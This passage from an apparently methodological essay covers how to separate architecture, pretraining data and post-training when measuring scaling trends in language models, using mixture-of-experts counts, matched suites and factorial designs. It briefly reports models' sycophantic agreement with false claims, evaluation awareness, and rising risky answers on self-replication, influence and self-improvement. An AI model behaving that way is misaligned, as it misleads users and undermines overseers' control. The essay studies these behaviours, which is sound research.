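Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. For each token, the router chooses two of the eight experts in each layer. The model needs memory for all 47 billion parameters, but its computation per token is similar to that of a 13-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

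No fixed conversion links the two counts. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) gives the approximations

N_total ≈ l·d² · (4 + 3n/g)

N_active ≈ l·d² · (4 + 3k/g)

where l is the number of layers, d is the model's width, n is the number of experts per layer and k is the number used per token. The granularity g is higher when each expert is smaller. Suppose that g is 1 and the router uses a quarter of the experts. With 8 experts, the active share is 10/28, or 36% of the total. With 64 experts, it is 52/196, or 27%. Two models with the same total size and the same fraction of experts in use can therefore differ in active size.

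A controlled experiment suggests that total and active parameters matter for different abilities. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of mixture-of-experts models under fixed compute budgets, varying the total parameters, the active parameters and the number of experts used per token. Performance on memorisation tasks improved with total parameters. On reasoning tasks, models with more active compute did better even at the same training loss (prediction error).

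Reasoning also depended on the number of training tokens per total parameter, and was best at a particular ratio. For example, two models that each have 1 billion active parameters and train on 100 billion tokens use about the same compute. If one has 2 billion total parameters and the other has 16 billion, the smaller model gets 50 tokens per parameter and the larger gets about 6. The larger model would probably memorise more facts but could be worse at reasoning.

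This experiment supports Tay and colleagues' general point that architecture changes what a model gains from scale. It also shows that the best design depends on the task as well as the budget. It did not retest their rankings or compare transformers with recurrent models.

### Factual knowledge and the two counts

Evidence from released models also links factual knowledge to total size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known university. A model cannot work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them in its parameters. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

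Li first reported that, for mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 79% of the variance in accuracy and active parameters explained 51%. The revised analysis, with 41 such models, lowers these figures to 67% and 41%, but the paper's abstract still gives the earlier ones.

The revision followed a replication by Benjamin and Lawrence, *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*. They found that Li's code raised negative scores on each difficulty level to zero, contrary to the original paper's description. This favoured small models, which guess more often and would otherwise have lost more points for wrong answers. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, for instance because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li has since dropped the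 penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 flawed questions, and now estimates 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method is too sensitive to such choices to establish the size of a closed model.

The advantage of total over active parameters is more secure. Benjamin and Lawrence argue that the gap in explained variance is partly an artefact, because the active counts mostly lie between 10 and 40 billion. When they compared typical errors in estimating a model's size, the two counts were closer, at a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. The narrow range helps to explain why active parameters predict poorly. But both regressions predict the same scores for the same models, so the one that explains more variance also makes smaller errors. With the revised figures, the typical error in predicted accuracy is

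√((1 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.67)) ≈ 1.34

times as large for active parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence also accept the main conclusion, since a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total and 37 billion active parameters performs on these questions like a dense model of 600 billion.

Released models with more total parameters may also have trained on more text, which could account for some of their knowledge. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because, in an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, memorisation improved with total parameters even under a fixed compute budget.

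### How the choice changes a trend

Suppose three dense models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters agree with users' false claims 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. The agreement rate falls by 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. A new mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total and 37 billion active parameters agrees 44% of the time.

| Count used for the new model | Predicted agreement | Measured agreement | Slope with the new model included |
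|---|---|---|---|
| Active, 37 billion | 44.3% | 44% | −10.1 |
| Total, 600 billion | 32.2% | 44% | −6.4 |

The new model fits the trend when size is measured in active parameters, but when size is measured in total parameters it is an exception and flattens the slope by more than a third. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, but its position on the horizontal axis differs by a factor of 16.

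Whether total or active parameters are the better count probably depends on the marker. If a model resists false claims because it knows more facts, as the 56-model study suggests, total parameters may be the better predictor. For agreement with opinions, no comparable evidence favours either count. Using training compute avoids the choice, since compute depends on active parameters and the number of tokens, but models with equal compute can still differ in how much they know.

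For closed models, a researcher usually has to estimate the model's size, and post-training can distort that estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6% of Li's questions correctly, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 answered only 51.1%. On one of the harder levels, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet. Li therefore attributes most of the drop to refusals rather than lost knowledge. Taken at face value, the scores would imply that Sonnet 4 is more than 20 times smaller than its predecessor. If the training that made Sonnet 4 more cautious also changed how readily it agrees with users, post-training would confound any trend between estimated size and sycophancy.

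## How to separate architecture, data and post-training

The nine cases differ in how well they separate these causes. For each, the table lists which differences between models the researchers studied, what they kept the same, and what happened to the trend.

| Case | What varied | What stayed the same | What became of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Size, developer, training stage | Questions | Weakened for opinions, reversed for facts |
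| Evaluation awareness | Size, family | Probe method | Weakened, with exceptions in two families |
| Coherent preferences and errors | Size, model generation, reasoning mode | Questions within each study | Undecided |
| Newcomb-like problems | Successive releases | Questions | Association held, cause undecided |
| Cognitive biases | Base model, finetuning data | Finetuning method | Undecided, with no consistent effect of size |
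| Political persuasion | Compute, developers' post-training | Finetuning data in one group of models | Held with identical tuning, undecided without it |
| Truthfulness | Size, developer, release date | Questions | Reversed in larger models |
| Benchmark forecasts | Compute, release date | Preparation for the test, after a correction | Held between scores, weakened for compute |
| Architecture | Attention or a fixed-size summary | Text, token order and seeds | Held for the order of learning, not for gains from scale |

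In most of these cases, the result changed when someone added a model family, a training stage or a different test. The two clearest trends are the rise of persuasiveness with compute and the order in which models learn word statistics. For each, a research team trained or finetuned the key models in the same way.

The cause of the difficulty differs between cases. Developers' post-training may have hidden a trend in persuasion. In the truthfulness and benchmark cases, the tests partly measured knowledge or practice with a format. For Newcomb-like problems, outsiders do not know what Anthropic changed between releases. Training models identically would help with persuasion and Newcomb-like problems, but it would not change what the truthfulness and benchmark tests measure.

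### Comparing released models

The weakest design correlates two quantities across whatever models are available. It shows that the quantities varied together in the sample, but any difference between developers could have produced the pattern.

A researcher can improve on this by adding known details of each model to the regression. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) did so for 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. It compared a predictor that used only the numbers of parameters and training tokens with one that also used details of the architecture and the pretraining mix, such as the share of computer code. The added details reduced the average prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. On TruthfulQA, the error fell from 2.75 to 2.29 percentage points, or about 17%. Architectural choices unrelated to size had minor effects.

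These percentages don't measure how much of performance is caused by design choices. If developers of larger models also choose better text, a prediction from size already includes part of the text's effect, as in the omitted-variable formula. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw causal conclusions from existing models, so they trained 460-million-parameter models to check two findings. The results mostly agreed with the analysis. More web text again went with lower accuracy on TruthfulQA, although a smoother measure was slightly better at 50% web text than at 30%. The experiment was small, but it is sensible to use pooled data to help choose which experiments to run.

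A stronger design gives each model family its own intercept (family fixed effects), which corrects for constant differences between families. The common slope is then an average that may not describe any family well.

Fitting a separate slope to the model sizes within each family shows whether the trend with size is similar across families. Each slope estimates what happens when a particular developer makes a larger model in its usual way. It does not isolate the effect of size if the developer also changes something else between sizes. For example, the use of distillation differs between sizes in Gemma 2, and the largest Qwen 3 model is a mixture of experts, while many of the smaller ones are dense.

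### How many independent models a sample contains

Models from one family resemble each other, so 15 related models contain less information than 15 independent ones. Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect. If a sample has n models, with m per family on average, and ρ is the correlation between two models of the same family, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

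The evaluation-awareness paper covers 15 models from four families, according to its abstract, so the average family size m is 3.75. If the within-family correlation ρ is 0.8, an assumed but plausible value for models that share a recipe, the design effect is 1 + 2.75 × 0.8 = 3.2. The 15 models are then about as informative as 4.7 independent ones.

Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of 0.6. With 15 independent models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.85. With the equivalent of 4.7, it runs from roughly −0.67 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be negative or positive.

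Testing more sizes of the same four families would barely help, because the effective sample size could not exceed 4/0.8 = 5 however many were tested. Adding families would help much more, provided that each contributes several models.

The formula applies directly to averages. For a slope, the loss also depends on how similar the capability scores are within a family. With ρ_C for that similarity and ρ_e for the correlation of the errors, the design effect is approximately

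1 + (m − 1) · ρ_C · ρ_e

If ρ_C is 0.5 and ρ_e is 0.8, the 15 models count as about 7.1 independent models. The lower figure of 4.7 applies when capability hardly varies within families. Comparing models of widely spaced sizes within a family therefore gives a more precise slope than comparing models that are nearly identical. Neither formula accounts for links between families, such as one developer training on another's outputs.

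### Base models, assistants and checkpoints

Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it holds architecture, size and pretraining fixed. The difference in their behaviour is the total effect of one developer's post-training on one base model. The comparison does not show which stage of post-training caused the difference, or whether another developer's recipe would have the same effect. The base model may also have already been trained on the kind of data used in post-training. For example, Ettinger and colleagues added instructions and reasoning traces to the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for post-training.

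Repeating the comparison at several sizes shows whether post-training has the same effect on small and large models. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 is particularly useful for this. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints for the OLMo 2 base model and each post-training stage at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 has the same set at 7 and 32 billion, and Tülu 3 has it at 8 billion.

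Checkpoints from successive training stages show when a behaviour appears. But each stage builds on the previous ones, so its effect may depend on the order. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares the stages of several open models. Preference training comes before reinforcement learning in OLMo 2 but after it in Apertus 1.5. If preference training affects these two models differently, the cause could be the preference data, the base model or the order.

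Developers can avoid part of this problem by training copies of the same checkpoint differently. The Olmo 3 lines come close to this, but the Instruct and Think lines are not fully independent. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains that the Instruct line goes through the Think line's supervised finetuning before its own. A habit that both models share may come from that common stage, and comparing them can't reveal the stage's effect. The RL-Zero line skips supervised finetuning, so it is a better comparison for studying that effect.

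Pretraining checkpoints can also help separate the effect of size from that of capability. A large model partway through training may predict text as well as a smaller model that has finished training. If the two behave differently, something other than their ability to predict text must be responsible. The cause could be size, but the smaller model has also seen more text, and the two are at different points in their training schedules. This comparison may matter less for forecasting, because developers build larger models to get better ones.

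### Matched model suites

A matched suite avoids many of these problems because one team trains all the models being compared. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) repeated the training of small Pythia models with new random seeds. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) varied the pretraining text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall et al., 2025) added 255 models trained with fixed amounts of compute.

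| Suite | Range of models | What varies besides size |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | Near-duplicate documents kept or removed |
| PolyPythias | 5 sizes, 14 to 410 million parameters | 10 random seeds |
| DataDecide | 14 sizes, 4 million to 1 billion parameters | 25 data recipes, 3 random seeds |
| Held and colleagues | 85 models per text collection, 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations | 3 text collections |

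All four suites contain only base models, so they can separate the effects of size from those of pretraining text, but they provide no evidence about post-training unless someone post-trains the models.

The model suites also hold different things fixed as size increases, so "scale" means something different in each. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. DataDecide keeps the ratio at 100 tokens per parameter, so its largest models are trained on about 250 times as much text as its smallest. Held and colleagues fixed the compute, tried different combinations of model size and amount of text, and used the best combination to fit their trends.

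Adding parameters and adding training data can affect a model's behaviour differently. Held and colleagues measured how well models predict written English from different countries. Increasing only the number of parameters changed the gaps in performance between the national varieties, whereas increasing only the amount of training text improved the predictions for all of them but left the gaps almost unchanged.

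Some training settings have to change with model size. In Pythia, the learning rate, which controls how much each step adjusts the parameters, is about eight times as high in the smallest model as in the largest. This is normal practice, but it means even the models in a matched suite differ in more than size.

### What the suites have found

Held and colleagues also reran Anthropic's 2022 model-written tests of risky behaviour on their models. For all three text collections, the probability that a model assigns to the risky answer rose with compute on questions about self-improvement, influence and self-replication. For scheming and incorrigibility (resisting correction), it stayed flat or fell slightly. The steepest fall was 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, or less than one point over the whole range of compute.

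This is better evidence than a trend across released models, because the architecture is the same and the split appears with all three kinds of text. The rising risks grew faster in models trained on the two collections based mainly on web pages. However, the smallest model in the UK persuasion experiments used about 70 times as much compute as the largest model here, so the results provide very little evidence about scheming in a capable assistant.

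A single training run can give misleading results. In PolyPythias, average accuracy varied little between seeds, but models that differed only in their seed often gave different answers to the same question. Their agreement at the end of training was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden jumps in prediction error during training. Pythia has only one run per text collection at each size above 410 million parameters, so nobody can tell whether any of those runs is unusual.

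DataDecide tested whether results from small models carry over to larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues ranked the 25 data recipes by the performance of 150-million-parameter models, then compared every pair of recipes at 1 billion parameters. The small-model ranking was correct for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same compute.

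This is encouraging for small-scale experiments, but about 60 of the 300 pairs were still ranked in the wrong order. Some of these errors are due to chance. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation in accuracy between seeds was as high as two points for some recipes, and the extra runs at smaller sizes stopped after a quarter of their training. Other errors may reflect recipes that help one size more than another. The tests also measured abilities, and nobody has shown that results from a small model predict a larger one's sycophancy equally well.

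Some effects appear mainly in larger models. In Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often its terms appeared in the training text, but only after about 45% of training. The correlation was largely absent from smaller models, so a suite that ended at 1 billion parameters would not have shown it.

Suites that compare architectures have a similar limitation. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares several architectures at equal training compute and finds that hybrid designs do better at mathematics, programming and question answering. These are capability results, and architecture could affect behaviour differently.

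### Full factorial training

The strongest design trains a model for every combination of the factors. With two architectures, two pretraining mixes and two post-training recipes, there are eight combinations. The marker of each model is then

M = average + A + D + P + AD + AP + DP + ADP + seed

where A, D and P are the effects of architecture, data and post-training. AD is the part of the data's effect that depends on the architecture, and the other combined terms work in the same way.

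Each main effect is the difference in means between one half of the models and the other, so every run helps to estimate every effect. If the marker's standard deviation between seeds is 0.1, as it was for many of the cognitive biases, eight runs give a main effect a standard error of about 0.07. Three seeds for each combination, or 24 runs, reduce it to about 0.04.

A researcher could save money by training only four of the eight combinations, chosen so that each factor is still balanced. But each factor's main effect would then be inseparable from the interaction between the other two. For example, the estimated effect of architecture would include any change that post-training makes to the effect of the data. This is a serious problem because such changes do occur. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, post-training reversed the order of two models trained on different text.

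Of the nine cases, Tice and colleagues' experiment and the cross-tuning study come closest to a full factorial design, but neither varied all three factors independently. Even a full factorial experiment identifies only the effects of the versions of each factor it includes. A forecaster who knows that one pretraining mix produces more sycophancy than another still does not know what a third would do. Researchers could test whether the effects change with scale by adding several model sizes, but this would cost much more.

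### A replication test for a scaling trend

Most researchers will continue to work with released models, so they need to test trends in ways that are difficult to pass by accident. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) provide a useful example in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as by making everyone do three months of national service after finishing their education. They translated the scenarios into seven more languages and scored each model's answer from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it).

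An appendix to the paper compares four sizes of Qwen 3, three of Gemma 3 and three of Mistral, although the text gives three sizes for every family. The paper reports no systematic relation between size and endorsement. A replication of this or any other claim about scale could proceed as follows.

1. Name the intervention. "A larger model" is ambiguous in Qwen 3, because its 235-billion-parameter version uses only 22 billion for each token. By active parameters, it falls between the 14- and 32-billion versions.
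2. Fix the marker and the prompt before testing. GPT-3.5's average endorsement was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi, a gap that could easily hide or imitate an effect of size. Free answers and numerical ratings also gave different results.
3. Report every family tested, including any that does not fit, with a separate result for each. Samway and colleagues plot all three, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen 2.5 out of their main analysis of evaluation awareness.
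4. Leave out one family at a time, refit the trend and predict the models in the missing family.
5. Publish predictions for models that do not exist yet, with the prompt, the formula and a margin of error. Ruan and colleagues' published curves did this for abilities.
6. Publish the result even if there is no trend, with an interval that shows which effects remain possible.

### Leaving out one family

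A false trend can survive the fourth step if the researcher checks only the sign of the slope. In the invented data on Alder, Birch and Cedar, the pooled slope is 0.76, even though the marker falls by 0.2 per point of capability within each family. The pooled slope stays positive when any one family is left out, at 0.52 without Alder, 0.52 without Cedar and 0.83 without Birch.

Predicting the missing family's models reveals the problem. The table compares Cedar's actual markers with predictions from the line fitted to Alder and Birch.

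| Cedar's capability | Predicted marker | Actual marker |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 38.4 | 60 |
| 80 | 43.6 | 58 |
| 90 | 48.8 | 56 |

The predictions are 7 to 22 points too low, and they rise with capability while the actual markers fall. The wrong direction is the more revealing error, because it remains even when the pooled line predicts a family's average exactly. This happens when Birch is the missing family, since Birch lies midway between the others. The test should therefore check both the level and the slope. It should also compare the errors with those of a simple guess, such as the average of the other families.

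Liu and colleagues tested their predictors by three-fold cross-validation, fitting them to two thirds of the models and predicting the rest. If a split puts some sizes of Pythia in the fitting set and others in the test set, the predictor can learn about the family before the test. Keeping each family in a single fold would show more clearly how well the predictors work on models from a new developer.

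Reanalysing existing models cannot replace predictions made in advance, because a researcher who has already seen all the model families can adjust the marker or the formula, even unintentionally, until the predictions for the left-out families look good.

### Missing null results

Samway and colleagues report a null result for size but give no slope, interval or significance test, so a reader cannot tell whether the data are compatible with a moderate trend. Individual families are also hard to interpret because each contains few models. Three scores fall into a perfectly rising or falling order by chance one time in three, and four scores one time in 12. A perfect order in the same direction in all three families would have been strong evidence, because the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 430, but a weaker trend could easily have gone unnoticed.

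They suggest that the other patterns in their results therefore reflect training data or alignment procedures rather than capability. This is possible, but the comparison cannot establish it. Finding no clear effect of size is not evidence for a particular alternative, and neither training data nor post-training varied independently of the other factors.

A result in an appendix is also easy to overlook. A reader who searches titles and abstracts for trends with scale will mostly find studies that report one. The sycophancy debate benefited from a null result that was much easier to find, because nostalgebraist stated it in a title: *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*.

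Selective reporting does more harm when researchers treat related models as independent. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 markers with no true trend should appear significant. If the design effect is 3.2 and the researcher ignores it, the threshold is effectively 1.96/√3.2 ≈ 1.10 standard errors. The false positive rate then rises to about 27%, or five or six of every 20 such markers. If an abstract reported only those, a reader could conclude that scale affects many behaviours when it affects none of the 20.

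Liu and colleagues checked for one form of selective reporting by examining whether less precise estimates of an architecture's benefit tended to be larger, as they would if researchers emphasised lucky results. After correction, the benefits of common architectural choices were small, at about 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. This method cannot correct for models that developers trained but never released. Researchers can reduce the problem by registering their markers and models before they run the tests.

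### When a full experiment is too expensive

One objection is that training leading models in every combination of architecture, data and post-training is too expensive. The Allen Institute's figures imply that one Olmo 3 model with 32 billion parameters costs about $2.3 million to pretrain and $0.4 million to post-train. Eight separate models would cost about $22 million, or about $13 million if each base model were shared between two post-training recipes, and either total covers only one seed. Leading models cost far more, and a company cannot delay a release to train several versions that it does not intend to sell.

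Training a model for every combination of architecture, data and post-training is impractical, but smaller controlled experiments are possible. Post-training costs less than pretraining, so a developer can train several assistants from one base model. It can leave out a stage, change the preference data or reverse the order of the stages, then run the same behavioural tests on every assistant.

Experiments with pretraining text can also start from a late checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training for some Pythia models after changing most masculine pronouns to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on a targeted benchmark. At Olmo 3's prices, repeating the last 7% would cost roughly $160,000. This is an experiment on a full-size model, but it estimates only the effect of changing text late in training, and changing earlier text may have a different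 effect.

Developers usually train small models to choose the data for a large one, so running behavioural tests on those models would add little cost. The tests would show how size and pretraining text interact, at least for behaviours that small models have. Developers could then check the most important findings on branches of the large model. They could also publish results for base models and say which models they distilled, even if they keep the training data secret.

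Outsiders can't vary the training of closed models, but they can randomise prompts, reasoning effort and the apparent purpose of a task while keeping the model the same. With open models, they could finetune every model identically, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, to study sycophancy, preferences or evaluation awareness. Repeating this with a second finetuning dataset would show whether how steeply the behaviour changes with size depends on the post-training. Researchers can also use the OLMo 2 checkpoints to compare training stages at four model sizes without any new training.

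Small experiments may still fail to predict what happens in much larger models, and that part of the objection has no complete answer. But outsiders and developers can detect such failures by using the small experiments to predict a new model's marker before its release, then testing the model with the same prompt. A large error would show that something relevant had changed, and branches from the new model's own base could help identify it.
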